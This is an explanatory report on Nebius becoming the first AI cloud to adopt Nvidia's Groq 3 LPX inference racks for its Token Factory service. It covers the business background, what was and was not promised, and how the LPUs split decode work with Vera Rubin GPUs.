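# Nebius as the first AI cloud to adopt Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX

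## Background: Nebius, Token Factory and the Groq chip

On 24 August, the chip designer Nvidia (2026) announced that Groq 3 LPX was in full production and that the Dutch company Nebius was the first AI cloud to adopt it. Groq 3 LPX is a rack of chips that speeds up the answers of AI models. Nebius plans to offer it through Token Factory, its service for running open models, whose trained weights anyone can download. The product is named after Groq, a separate company that licensed its chip technology to Nvidia in December 2025.

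### Inference, and how a coding agent uses it

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Training largely stops once the model is built, but inference continues for as long as people use it. In June, Groq (2026) estimated that inference would eventually need 15 to 20 times as much computing as training. Groq sells inference and did not explain how it reached this figure, so it is better read as a statement of what the industry is betting on than as a forecast.

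Models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. An agent is an AI system that completes a task through many model calls and tool uses in sequence, whereas a chatbot turns one question into one answer. Nvidia is selling LPX for use with agents.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a web shop charges sales tax twice. The agent's software sends the model the request, standing instructions and a list of the project's files. The model returns a short command to open one of the files. The software opens it, adds the contents to the running record and calls the model again. This time the model returns an edit. The software applies it and runs the project's tests, one test fails, and the error message goes back to the model in another call. Each call has to wait for the previous one to finish. In its post on the adoption, Nebius says a single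 task takes dozens of sequential calls, while Nvidia writes of hundreds or thousands of inference steps.

Every call has two phases, prefill and decode, which Nebius calls "context" and "generation". In prefill, the model reads the prompt, which for the tax bug means the instructions, the files opened so far and the latest error message. Because all of that text already exists, the hardware can work on many tokens at once. It stores intermediate results for them in the KV cache, which the model uses to generate each new token. In decode, the model writes its answer. An ordinary answer has to be generated one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. A call in the middle of the bug hunt might read 60,000 tokens and write 500.

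The time spent writing those 500 tokens adds up over many calls. If the agent makes 40 calls and writes 500 tokens in each, it writes 20,000 tokens, which takes 200 seconds at 100 tokens per second and about 13 seconds at 1,500. A thousand calls of the same size would take roughly 83 minutes at the lower speed and five and a half at the higher. The call counts and sizes are invented for illustration, but the speeds come from SiliconANGLE (2026). Its report on the first presentation of LPX in March contrasted 100 tokens per second, which might suit a human reader, with the 1,500 that Nvidia was aiming at for communication between agents. These calculations leave out prefill and the time the tools take. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a slow test suite gains little from faster decode.

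These are all output speeds, meaning tokens per second delivered to one user or agent. Throughput is the total number of tokens per second that a system delivers to all its users. An operator can raise throughput by serving many people at once on the same chips, but each of them may then wait longer. A cloud company cares about both, because customers notice output speed, and throughput largely determines how many customers can share the cost of the machine.

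### Where Nebius came from

*Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026) calls Nebius a neocloud, meaning a cloud company built mainly to rent out AI computing power. CoreWeave is another. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, by contrast, first developed their clouds to host websites, databases and office software. Nebius prefers to call itself "the AI cloud company", as it did when reporting its third-quarter results in November (Nebius, 2026).

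Nebius is a young business within an older company, Yandex N.V., the Dutch parent of the Russian internet group Yandex. Yandex began as a search engine in 1997 and listed its shares on Nasdaq in 2011. Nasdaq suspended trading in the shares on 28 February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In February 2024 the parent agreed to sell all its Russian assets, along with some international businesses, to a consortium of buyers.

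The sale closed on 15 July 2024, and Yandex N.V.'s chairman, John Boynton, said that "all connections with Russia have now been severed." The deal valued the businesses at about $5.4 billion, according to Yandex N.V.'s *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses* (2024). The buyers paid $2.8 billion in cash and the rest in 162.5 million of Yandex N.V.'s own shares, which left far fewer shares with outside investors. The company kept about 1,300 employees.

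The company renamed itself Nebius Group in August 2024, and its shares resumed trading on Nasdaq on 21 October under the symbol NBIS. Arkady Volozh, a co-founder of Yandex, runs the company from Amsterdam. When Nebius (2024) announced its return to the exchange, it had about $2 billion in cash and run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $120 million. It expected to have more than 20,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run, installed by the end of that year.

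The core business was, and still is, a cloud for AI work. It provides clusters of GPUs, storage, and the software to manage them, using servers and racks that Nebius designs itself. Three smaller businesses also came from the old group. Toloka supplies data for training and evaluating AI models, TripleTen retrains people for technology jobs, and Avride develops driverless cars and delivery robots. Nebius also holds a stake in ClickHouse, a database company that began inside Yandex.

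These side businesses now bring in very little of Nebius's revenue. Yicai's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026) reports revenue of $981 million for the third quarter of 2026, of which the AI cloud brought in $974 million, or more than 99 percent. Any effect LPX has on Nebius's revenue will appear in the AI cloud figure.

### Token Factory

A customer who rents GPUs from a neocloud still has to load a model, install the software that serves it, spread requests across the machines, and add or release machines as traffic changes. Token Factory does this work for the customer. The customer's program sends text to a network address, called an endpoint, and gets the model's tokens back.

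Nebius launched the service on 5 November 2025. The launch models included OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg's *Nebius Releases Platform to Run Open Models, Rivaling Microsoft* (2025). The article described the product as part of an attempt to capture a broader piece of the AI boom. The service appeals to Nebius because a company that only rents out chips competes mostly on price and availability and leaves the software business built on those chips to others.

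Customers can buy access through serverless or dedicated endpoints. A serverless endpoint runs on machines that many customers share, so a developer can start without reserving capacity. Providers in this industry usually charge for serverless access by the token. A dedicated endpoint reserves capacity for one customer, which suits an application with heavy, steady traffic or a company that wants to run a custom model, such as an open model it has trained further on its own documents. Nebius quotes sub-second latency targets for its dedicated endpoints.

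The endpoints come with autoscaling, which adds capacity as requests rise, and observability, meaning logs and measurements of what the system is doing. Businesses expect both before they put real users on a service. Function calling and structured outputs matter particularly for agents. Function calling lets a model output a tool request that a program can execute, and structured outputs keep its answers in a fixed format. In the web-shop example, the model would use function calling to send the command to open a file. If it wrote the command in ordinary prose, the agent's software would have to infer what to do.

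Nebius is targeting fast decode at developers of multi-agent systems, real-time coding assistants and latency-sensitive reasoning applications. These customers mostly don't see which chips run behind an endpoint, so Nebius can add new hardware there without asking them to rebuild their programs. It says that teams already on Token Factory will reach LPX by selecting a different model option.

### How Groq's technology reached Nvidia

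Jonathan Ross founded Groq in 2016. The company is unrelated to Grok, the chatbot that began at Elon Musk's xAI. Groq designed a chip it calls a language processing unit, or LPU. The LPU keeps its working data in fast on-chip memory (SRAM), while a GPU fetches most of its working data from separate memory chips beside it. Groq sold the chip and also ran a cloud service, GroqCloud, where developers could use open models on LPUs, much as Token Factory's customers use them on Nvidia's GPUs.

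On 24 December 2025 Groq announced that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia on a non-exclusive basis, which lets Groq keep using the technology and license it to others. Ross, the company's president Sunny Madra and other staff would join Nvidia to develop the licensed technology. Groq would stay independent, with its finance chief, Simon Edwards, becoming chief executive, and GroqCloud would continue without interruption. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reported that Nvidia gained the right to build Groq's chip design into its own future products. In a memo quoted the same day by SiliconANGLE (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly told employees that the company would integrate Groq's low-latency processors into its designs for AI data centres.

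The most commonly cited price for the deal, $20 billion, comes from a CNBC report that at first described the deal as an outright acquisition. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025) traces the report to Alex Davis, whose investment firm Disruptive had backed Groq. Nvidia reported a lower figure in its annual filing. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), Nvidia paid $13.0 billion at closing and owed another $4.0 billion within a year, for a total of $17 billion. Part of the difference may be Nvidia stock for Groq employees whose shares had not yet vested, since accountants usually count such grants as future pay rather than as part of the purchase price.

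Nvidia appears to have bought most of what made Groq a chip company, although the deal was structured as a non-exclusive licence. Nvidia recorded $14.4 billion of the price as goodwill and only $2.5 billion as developed technology. Goodwill is the part of a price left over after the buyer has valued everything it can identify, and under American accounting rules it arises only when a company takes over a business. The Decoder's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal sure looks like an acquisition* cites an Axios report that about 90 percent of Groq's workforce was going to Nvidia. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* reproduces a note by Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, who saw antitrust as the main risk and wrote that the non-exclusive form "may keep the fiction of competition alive". Nvidia did not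 buy Groq's cloud, data centres or name, and it still uses the marks "Groq" and "LPU" under licence.

Nvidia (2026) presented the first product, Groq 3 LPX, on 16 March at GTC, its developer conference. It is a rack of 256 LPUs meant to work beside the Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's new rack of 72 GPUs. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026) noted that the LPU became the seventh chip in the Vera Rubin platform, which Nvidia had previously described as having six. The March and August announcements are easy to confuse because both contain the words "full production". In March Nvidia described the seven chips, including the LPU, as in full production and promised the LPX rack for the second half of the year. It did not describe Groq 3 LPX that way until August.

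### Groq as a separate company

Groq has rebuilt itself around its inference cloud, the part of the business that Nvidia did not take. In June 2026, under another new chief executive, Adam Winter, it raised $650 million to expand that cloud. It said the money would help equip its data centres with its latest inference technology, including Nvidia's LPX, which is based on technology Groq invented.

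Groq raised a further $350 million on 17 August, a week before Nvidia's announcement, in a round that Disruptive led and Nvidia planned to join. Groq (2026) gave its valuation as $3.5 billion, about half its valuation before the licensing deal. The company runs 13 data centres in North America, Europe, the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, counts more than six million developers as users, and expects to grow from 54 megawatts of power to over 200 in 2027.

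Groq is therefore a competitor of Nebius as well as being connected to the chip. Both companies sell developers access to AI models through a cloud, and Nvidia said in August that Groq plans to be among the earliest adopters of LPX after Nebius. Groq also believes it has the only engineering team with hands-on experience of running LPUs at scale. The departure of about nine-tenths of its staff casts some doubt on that claim, but Groq has run such chips for paying customers for years, while Nebius built its cloud on GPUs.

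## What Nebius promised, to whom and by when

Nebius was still only planning to run LPUs in August. Nvidia's press release of 24 August and an undated post on Nebius's website both describe the plan, but neither gives a launch date.

### The commitments

Nvidia wrote that Nebius "plans to bring" LPX to Token Factory, which is more cautious than Nebius's own wording. Nebius wrote that LPX and the Vera Rubin NVL72 "will run" on the platform its customers already use, "initially supporting a subset of models". In effect, Nebius has committed to offering faster versions of some of the open models on Token Factory at some point.

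The other commitments are about making LPX easy to adopt. Danila Shtan, Nebius's chief technology officer, said in Nvidia's release that LPX would arrive "through the same API developers are already using". An API is the fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. Nebius added that customers would need no new SDK (the code library a programmer installs to use a service), no new supplier and no new billing arrangement. The developer of the web-shop agent would only need to change the model's name in each request and would go on paying Nebius as before.

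This matters because new AI chips often need their own software, and a team that has built everything around GPUs has good reason not to start again for more speed. Nebius makes the same argument in its post and offers to do the difficult part itself.

However, the promise of an easy switch holds only for models in the subset. If the web-shop agent runs on a DeepSeek model and Nebius starts LPX with other models, the developer can either wait or move the agent to a model that LPX supports. Moving the agent takes much more work than editing a name. Models differ in how they follow instructions and call tools, so the developer would have to adjust the prompts and test the whole agent again.

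Nebius also hasn't made it entirely clear which Token Factory features will work with LPX from the start. It mentions autoscaling and observability in the sentence about LPX. It lists function calling, structured outputs and safety guardrails as features that Token Factory "already ships", then says that developers will call LPX the way they call every other endpoint. The natural reading is that all of these features will carry over. But agents depend on reliable tool calls, so a team should test function calling on LPX before moving real traffic to it. Nebius doesn't say whether it will offer LPX through serverless endpoints, dedicated endpoints or both.

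Nebius has not promised a specific output speed. Both companies quote 3,400 tokens per second, but that is a benchmark result for one model and one user. Nebius's sub-second latency targets apply to the dedicated endpoints it already sells, and they are not guarantees. A customer who needs a certain speed would want it in a service-level agreement, a contract clause that usually entitles the customer to compensation if the service falls short.

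### The intended customers

The developers Nebius is targeting want faster decode for different reasons. In a multi-agent pipeline, agents pass work to one another, so a slow answer from one can hold up the rest. A coding assistant has a user waiting for its response. Reasoning models often write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, and they generate all of it during decode.

Nebius focuses particularly on teams that already run production traffic on Token Factory. They are the easiest customers to win because they have accounts and working programs there and already pay Nebius. The promise of "no migration" means little to a company that uses another provider, since it would still have to move to Token Factory first.

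Neither Nebius nor Nvidia named a customer for the service in these announcements. Nvidia's release quotes only Shtan and Jensen Huang, and Nebius's post quotes nobody. Nvidia does name end users when it has them. In July, it said Google Cloud's first Vera Rubin machines were running for the London startup Ineffable Intelligence, and it quoted one of the startup's co-founders. Nebius may well have customers privately testing LPX or waiting for it, but there is no public evidence of demand from a specific company.

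### The missing terms

Nebius and Nvidia did not give the launch date, price, regions, number of racks, contract value or list of models.

The missing detail that matters most to a developer is the price. Nebius promises "lowest token cost" in a heading but gives no figure and doesn't say whose cost it means. It also promises "no new billing setup", which covers how customers will pay but not how much. On a conference call about the launch, Nvidia senior director Dion Harris said LPX would let providers offer "a premium service tier" to the customers who care most about delay, according to Deep News' *Nvidia Confirms Groq Racks Will Go Live This Year*. If Nebius does this, tokens from LPX will cost more than ordinary tokens from the same model. The web-shop developer would then have to decide whether finishing a task some minutes sooner is worth the higher bill.

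The announcements don't give the number of racks, which an investor would want to know. A cloud company could become the first adopter by ordering one rack of 256 LPUs or several hundred racks. The announcements also don't specify whether Nebius has bought the racks, leased them or reached some other arrangement with Nvidia. Without the size or value of the order, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether it is a trial or a major investment.

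The regions matter to customers who have to keep their data in Europe or who want a data centre near their users. LPX works with Vera Rubin racks, so Nebius will probably install it where it already has those. The one such site that Nvidia has named is in Finland, which makes Finland a reasonable guess for the first location, though Nebius may start in the United States.

Gemma 4 31B, the open model used in the speed test, is the only model that both companies name in connection with LPX. Neither company has said that Token Factory will offer it on LPX, though it would be an obvious candidate for the first group of models.

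### "Adopt", "purchase" and "deploying"

Both companies say that Nebius is the first AI cloud to "adopt" LPX. "Adopt" can mean deciding to use a product, ordering it or putting it to work, and these may be many months apart. This vagueness lets the companies announce a first before there is a service to show.

Journalists tended to use more definite wording than the companies did. Wheatley wrote that Nebius had signed on as the first customer "to commit to using the new chip", which is close to what the companies said. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* went further, calling Nebius the first AI cloud to "purchase" the system and adding that it "is deploying" LPX in Token Factory. A purchase is plausible, though neither company uses the word. "Is deploying" suggests that installation had already begun in August, which neither announcement supports.

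Techzine's account also calls for caution because it introduces Nebius, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI as the first customers, but the details further down concern different products. CoreWeave is using Nvidia's networking equipment to connect Vera Rubin racks, and SpaceXAI has chosen Nvidia's Vera CPUs. The mix-up probably comes from an Nvidia blog post, published on the day of the announcement, that listed all three companies as adopters of parts of the Vera Rubin platform. The post lists only Nebius as an adopter of LPX, and Nvidia uses the future tense there, writing that adding LPX "will boost" performance in Token Factory.

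Nebius's own post uses the future tense, "will run", in the sentence that describes the arrangement, and "plans to bring" is the safest description of what Nebius had undertaken to do. A hurried reader could also conclude from this post that LPX was ready to use, because one heading reads "Developers get speed, scale, and lowest token cost" and the post ends with an invitation to get started on Token Factory.

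### The "when-and-if-available" disclaimer

Near the end of its release, Nvidia warns that many of the products and features it describes will be offered "on a when-and-if-available basis". It adds that its statements are not a commitment, promise or legal obligation, and that it alone decides whether and when to release its products. It accepts no liability if they arrive late or never, so cloud companies and developers who plan around the announcement do so at their own risk.

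A second passage, meant for investors, identifies which of Nvidia's statements are forecasts. American securities law gives companies some protection against lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if they identify the forecasts and warn of what could change the outcome. Nvidia's list includes its expectations about product availability and arrangements with partners, and the plan to bring LPX to Token Factory involves both. Nvidia also says it has no duty to update these statements unless the law requires it, so its silence since August would not mean that the plan is on schedule.

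Technology companies routinely use language like this, and it is no sign that Nvidia doubts LPX. It also does not weaken every claim in the release equally. "Now in full production" describes the present, so Nvidia would have a hard time defending it as a forecast if it were false. But full production only means that Nvidia is making the racks in quantity, and Nvidia did not say that Nebius had received any.

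The disclaimer covers Nvidia's products. Nebius's obligations to its customers depend on its contracts with them, and its post contains no dated promises.

### Where the year-end date comes from

Several news reports nevertheless give a date. Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA (NVDA)’s $20 Billion Groq Bet Goes Live This Year*, from 6 September, attributes the news to CNBC. Deep News and the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (财联社), in *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026), report the same information. All three reports rely on one Nvidia executive, Harris, the director who spoke of a premium tier. The Deep News and Cailian reports also make nearly the same points in nearly the same order, so they very likely share an original and shouldn't count as separate confirmations. Nebius did not repeat the date in its post.

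What Harris said would happen later this year is also less clear than the headlines suggest. Deep News reports that the racks will go into Nebius's platform alongside Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs, with availability planned for later this year. In the Cailian version, the racks will go into Nebius's data centres and come online later this year. Both reports quote Harris directly on other matters but paraphrase the date.

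In both versions, the date applies to the racks at Nebius, so it is more specific than Nvidia's March promise to supply LPX in the second half of 2026, which covered Nvidia's shipments in general. Neither version gives a clear date for the service. "Availability" could mean that customers will be able to use LPX through Token Factory by the end of the year, but it could equally mean that the machines will be running by then.

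Weeks or months could pass between a rack's arrival and the opening of the service. The operator has to connect the rack's power, liquid cooling and network, test it, load the models and check that they give correct answers under heavy traffic. A careful company would do all this before offering the rack to customers whose own products depend on it. Nebius could meet Harris's date with working racks in December and still not open the service until 2027.

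### Vera Rubin at Nebius

LPX is an extension of the Vera Rubin NVL72, so Nebius needs working Vera Rubin racks before it can use LPX as Nvidia intends. Nebius had planned to offer Vera Rubin from the second half of 2026. In July, Nvidia wrote on its blog that Nebius had recently received its first NVL72 at its site in Finland and would install many more around the world. Nvidia described Nebius as an early provider of the platform in Europe and the United States.

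Customers could not necessarily use that system as soon as it arrived. Nvidia said Nebius had early access to verify "the entire stack before customers run their workloads". At CoreWeave, the first AI cloud to get an NVL72 running and validated, the work took months of joint engineering with Nvidia. Nebius may have moved faster because it could benefit from what Nvidia had learned there, but LPX adds a different kind of chip to a platform that Nebius was only starting to install.

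In a later, undated entry on the same blog, Nvidia lists Nebius, CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle among the partners with Vera Rubin racks running. This is the best sign that the groundwork for LPX is in place. Nvidia doesn't say there how many racks Nebius is running or whether they serve Token Factory, and it doesn't mention LPX racks at Nebius.

### The position in December 2026

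There is no public report that the service has started. A news search for a launch turns up only articles from August and September, all of which describe it as upcoming. In early December, Nebius's post about the adoption was still in the future tense.

This is fairly weak evidence that LPX is unavailable, because cloud companies often add an option to a hosted service without a press release and seldom update the tense of old posts. But Nebius had made a point of being first, so it would probably have advertised the opening. LPX is most likely not yet open to customers in general, although Nebius may be running a private trial or may have launched it quietly.

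Developers can check whether Token Factory's model list has an LPX option and its price page has a price for it. The documentation should then show whether function calling works with that option and which kinds of endpoint support it. A start date would probably appear in the release notes. Investors can look for a statement from Nebius, in a shareholder letter or on an earnings call, that LPX is in service and earning revenue.

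Harris's date has not passed, since "later this year" runs until 31 December. Nebius may have trouble with its data centres as well as with the new chips, since Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reported delays at them alongside its third-quarter results on 12 November. If Nebius has no LPX racks running by the end of the year, Nvidia will have missed the date its own executive gave, but Nebius set no date in its announcement.

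## How Groq 3 LPX and Vera Rubin share the work

An LPX rack reads its fast memory about 25 times as quickly as a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack does, but has less than a hundredth as much. Nvidia therefore divides each request between the two. The GPUs in the Vera Rubin rack process the prompt, and the LPUs in the LPX rack do some or all of the work of generating the answer.

### Why memory bandwidth limits decode

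A language model consists mostly of weights, or parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. To write one token, the hardware has to read and calculate with every weight the model uses for that token (the active weights), and read the whole KV cache. It has to read everything again for the next token.

Prefill does more calculation with each weight fetched from memory than decode does. When a chip processes the web-shop agent's 60,000-token prompt, it can fetch a weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens. In decode for a single user, it does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight it fetches. The fetch takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, therefore describe decode as limited by memory.

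This limits output speed to the memory bandwidth (the bytes the hardware can read per second) divided by the bytes it has to read for each token.

GPU operators usually get around the problem by batching, which means generating tokens for many users at once so that the hardware reads the weights once for all of them. But each user has a separate KV cache, which the hardware must read in full regardless of batch size. Large batches also slow each user's answer, so LPX is meant for small batches, in which the hardware has to read the weights very often.

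### The LPU, the GPU and their racks

A Rubin GPU uses separate, stacked memory chips called HBM. The LPU's SRAM is much faster, but it takes up so much space that little fits on a chip.

| | Groq 3 LPU | Rubin GPU | LPX rack | Vera Rubin NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 1 | 1 | 256 LPUs | 72 GPUs |
| Fast memory | 0.5 GB SRAM | 288 GB HBM4 | 128 GB SRAM | 20.7 TB HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 150 TB/s | about 22 TB/s | 40 PB/s | 1.6 PB/s |
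| Time to read all of it once | 3.3 microseconds | 13 milliseconds | 3.3 microseconds | 13 milliseconds |

The LPU and LPX figures come from Nvidia's product page. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes, so 256 chips at 150 TB/s total 38.4 PB/s, which Nvidia rounds to 40. The NVL72 totals come from an Nvidia post from May, and the figures for one GPU are those totals divided by 72. The times in the last row are calculated from the other figures.

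One LPU therefore reads data almost seven times as fast as one Rubin GPU, but its memory is less than one five-hundredth the size. The LPU does much less arithmetic per second. An LPX rack performs 315 quadrillion operations per second, while an NVL72 performs up to 3,600 quadrillion. Nvidia measures the LPUs in an 8-bit number format and the GPUs in a 4-bit one, which raises the GPUs' figure, but this effect is far too small to explain the gap.

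Almost no useful model fits in an LPU's half gigabyte of SRAM, so the connections between LPUs are as important as the chips. Each LPU has 96 links with a combined bandwidth of 2.5 TB/s, and the total across the rack is 640 TB/s. The rack also has 12 TB of DDR5, ordinary server memory that is far slower than SRAM but can hold data that doesn't fit on the chips.

Descriptions of the rack's interior differ because Nvidia changed the design. In March Nvidia presented a rack with 32 trays of eight LPUs. Patel and colleagues wrote that month that this version would not ship and that the production tray would hold 16. On 2 December Nvidia (2026) described a rack with 16 trays of 16 LPUs, which kept the total at 256.

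### A request from prompt to answer

In one call from the middle of the tax-bug hunt, the model reads 60,000 tokens and writes 500. The call first goes to Dynamo, Nvidia's software for distributing inference work across machines, which sends the prompt to Rubin GPUs. The GPUs build the KV cache in their HBM. Most of this prompt is the same as in the agent's previous call. If a group of GPUs still holds the KV cache from that call, Dynamo can send the new call there, and the GPUs need to process only the new text.

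The operator can then split the decode work in different ways, three of which Nvidia described in a technical post on the day of the August announcement.

The simplest arrangement leaves all of decode to LPX. The GPUs send the KV cache across once per turn, and the LPUs keep it in SRAM with the weights and generate all 500 tokens. Suppose the cache is 10 GB. Each LPX tray has two 400-gigabit-per-second Ethernet links, so a rack has 32, which could move the cache in about 6 milliseconds if they shared the load evenly. A single tray's links would take 100 milliseconds, which is significant next to the roughly 150 milliseconds needed to generate 500 tokens at the speed of the August benchmark.

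This arrangement works only if the weights and the KV cache both fit in SRAM. For larger models Nvidia proposes attention–FFN disaggregation, or AFD, which splits the work inside each layer of the model. A model is a stack of layers, and every layer has two main parts. The attention part uses the KV cache to bring in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward network (FFN) then transforms the data for each token separately. With AFD, the hardware repeats these steps for every layer of every token:

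1. The GPUs compute attention, using the KV cache in their HBM.
2. They send the result, a list of a few thousand numbers, over Ethernet to the LPUs.
3. The LPUs run it through the FFN weights in their SRAM.
4. The LPUs send the new numbers back, and the GPUs start on the next layer.

The split suits the chips because the KV cache grows with every token the agent reads or writes, while the FFN weights stay the same size. As StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) points out, the weights take up the same space whether the context is 1,000 tokens or a million. An operator can therefore work out how many LPX racks a model's FFN weights need before knowing how long its customers' prompts will be. Longer contexts put more load on the GPUs, which have spare memory.

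DeepSeek R1 illustrates how much data AFD sends between the racks. It has 61 layers and represents each token with 7,168 numbers. At two bytes per number, the GPUs send about 14 kilobytes per layer and get the same amount back, for a total of 1.7 megabytes per token. At 400 tokens per second, one user would generate 0.7 gigabytes of traffic per second. The links of one LPX tray can carry 100 gigabytes per second, enough for many users even if the software has to send several copies of the data to different LPUs.

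Delay is harder to deal with. At 400 tokens per second, each token takes 2.5 milliseconds, which leaves 41 microseconds per layer for attention, the FFN and the round trip. At 3,400 tokens per second, each layer would have less than five microseconds. AFD probably can't reach benchmark speeds on a model with this many layers, and Nvidia's projection for a 2-trillion-parameter model assumes about 400 tokens per second.

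AFD could also leave each rack idle while the other works. Nvidia avoids this by dividing users into small groups, so that the GPUs compute attention for one group while the LPUs run the FFN for another. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports this from a talk Nvidia gave at the Hot Chips conference in August. The overlap raises throughput but doesn't make any single token arrive sooner, since each token still has to pass through every layer in order.

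### Scheduling every transfer in advance

The LPUs also have to exchange data with one another. To finish a layer quickly, LPX splits the layer's calculations across many chips and then combines their partial results, a technique called tensor parallelism. This is faster only if combining the results takes less time than splitting the calculations saves.

*Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* (Peddie, 2026) gives the time for one transfer as A + N/B, where A is a fixed delay before any data arrives, N is the amount of data and B is the bandwidth of the link. The fixed delay covers choosing a route, getting both chips ready and settling conflicts when two transfers need the same link. LPUs send data in 320-byte units, and a single link moves one in about 23 nanoseconds. If the fixed delay were one microsecond, doubling the bandwidth would save about 11 nanoseconds, while halving the delay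 would save 500. The fixed delay matters less for GPUs working on large batches, because they send much more data at a time.

LPX cuts the delay by planning every calculation and transfer before the model starts running. The compiler, the program that turns a model into instructions for the chips, plans these operations to the exact clock cycle, and an LPU goes through 1.5 billion cycles per second. This precision is possible because the chip leaves out the features that make timing vary on other processors. For instance, it has no caches, so the compiler can always determine where a piece of data is and how long fetching it will take. Data moves one step per cycle inside the chip, so the compiler can predict when it will arrive by counting the steps.

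The same plan covers the links between chips. An LPU sends data on the cycle when it is ready, and the receiving chip uses it on the cycle when it arrives, without the two exchanging requests first. The transfers carry no addresses because the plan already determines where each one goes. An LPU can also send the first 320 bytes of a result while it is still calculating the rest. Each chip runs on its own clock, and clocks drift slightly, so the hardware keeps correcting them to keep hundreds of chips synchronized.

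Tests that Nvidia (2026) reported on 1 December give some evidence that the timing is as steady as the company promises. They used "decision models", which return a single judgement, such as whether an agent's tool call looks safe. The 95th-percentile response time on LPX was within 2 percent of the median, so at most one request in twenty took over 2 percent longer than a typical one. This is impressive, but a decision model does not write hundreds of tokens in sequence, and the tests give little indication of how steady an agent's calls would be on a busy shared service.

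The LPX side follows a fixed plan, but the GPUs and the Ethernet network do not. Each tray therefore connects to them through FPGAs, chips with reconfigurable circuits, which convert the LPUs' signals to Ethernet and absorb the differences in timing. A request may also wait in Dynamo's queue before any of this begins. A Token Factory customer would experience the combined delay, and the compiler controls only part of it.

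### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, the third arrangement in Nvidia's August post, a small draft model on LPX's LPUs quickly proposes the next few tokens. A larger model on the GPUs then checks them all in one pass, accepts those consistent with its own predictions and rejects the rest. Checking several tokens takes the GPUs little longer than generating one, because they read the weights and the KV cache only once for the whole group.

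In the web-shop example, the draft model might propose the next five tokens of a line of code. If the large model accepts the first four, the agent gets those four plus the large model's choice for the fifth in a single pass. When done properly, speculative decoding doesn't lower the quality of the answer, because the large model accepts or replaces every proposed token. Patel and colleagues estimate that it usually adds 1.5 to 2 tokens per pass. The gain is larger for predictable text, such as routine code, and smaller when the draft model often guesses wrong.

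Each rack keeps a KV cache for its own model, and little more than the draft tokens crosses the network. But Patel and colleagues estimate that draft models take up tens of gigabytes, and one LPX tray has 8 GB of SRAM. A 20 GB draft model would therefore need the SRAM of three trays or have to use the slower DDR5.

LPX can probably also use speculative decoding when it handles all of decode. Nvidia doesn't mention a draft model in describing the August speed tests, but in the coding test the same system's speed varied considerably from task to task. A machine that runs on a fixed schedule should take nearly the same time for every pass, so the speed most likely varied because some passes produced more accepted tokens than others.

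### A model that fits in one rack

Gemma 4 31B, the model in those tests, is a dense model, so it uses all 31 billion of its parameters for every token. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 31 GB, which leaves 97 GB of an LPX rack's memory free.

One Rubin GPU reads about 22 TB per second, so it can read 31 GB about 710 times a second. Without speculative decoding, it could therefore deliver at most about 710 tokens per second to one user. An LPX rack, which reads 38.4 PB per second, could deliver at most about 1.2 million. If each token also required reading a 10 GB KV cache, these limits would fall to roughly 540 for the GPU and 940,000 for the rack.

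The measured speed was around 3,400 tokens per second, less than 0.3 percent of the rack's ceiling without a cache. At that speed each token takes about 290 microseconds, while reading all the weights at full bandwidth takes 0.8 microseconds. If speculative decoding produced several tokens per pass, the rack made fewer passes through the model each second, and the gap is even wider.

The rack falls short of its ceiling mostly because a token has to go through the model's layers one after another, while the rack reaches its full bandwidth only when all 256 LPUs are reading at once. To reach the ceiling with a 60-layer model, the rack would have to finish each layer in 13 nanoseconds, or about 20 clock cycles. In that time the chips would have to read the weights, do the arithmetic, exchange partial results and add them up, but moving a single 320-byte unit over one link takes longer than 13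 nanoseconds.

Comparing a whole LPX rack with one GPU also understates what GPUs can do, because an operator can split the model across several of them. Eight GPUs have a combined ceiling of about 5,700 tokens per second, and all 72 in an NVL72 have a ceiling above 50,000. A Vera Rubin rack therefore has more than enough bandwidth in theory to match the LPX result, but Nvidia says GPUs lose too much time coordinating with one another at such small batch sizes. If Nvidia is right, LPX's speed on a model of this size depends as much on how its chips exchange data as on their SRAM.

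### A model that needs eight racks

A model with 2 trillion parameters at half a byte each needs about 1,000 GB. At 128 GB per LPX rack, the weights alone would fill 7.8 racks. Eight racks, or 2,048 chips, would leave only 24 GB for all users' KV caches.

Models this large are usually mixtures of experts, where the FFN in most layers consists of many smaller networks called experts. DeepSeek R1 has 256 of them in each of 58 layers. Such a model uses only a few experts per layer for each token, so the hardware reads only a small part of the weights. But it has to keep all the weights in memory because the next token may use different experts. On LPX, memory capacity limits such a model long before bandwidth does.

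AFD solves the KV cache problem by leaving the cache on the GPUs, but it does much less to reduce the weights that the LPUs must hold. StorageReview calculated that the FFN, which AFD puts on the LPUs, makes up 95 to 99 percent of the weights in the leading open mixture-of-experts models. A 2-trillion-parameter model would still need eight racks.

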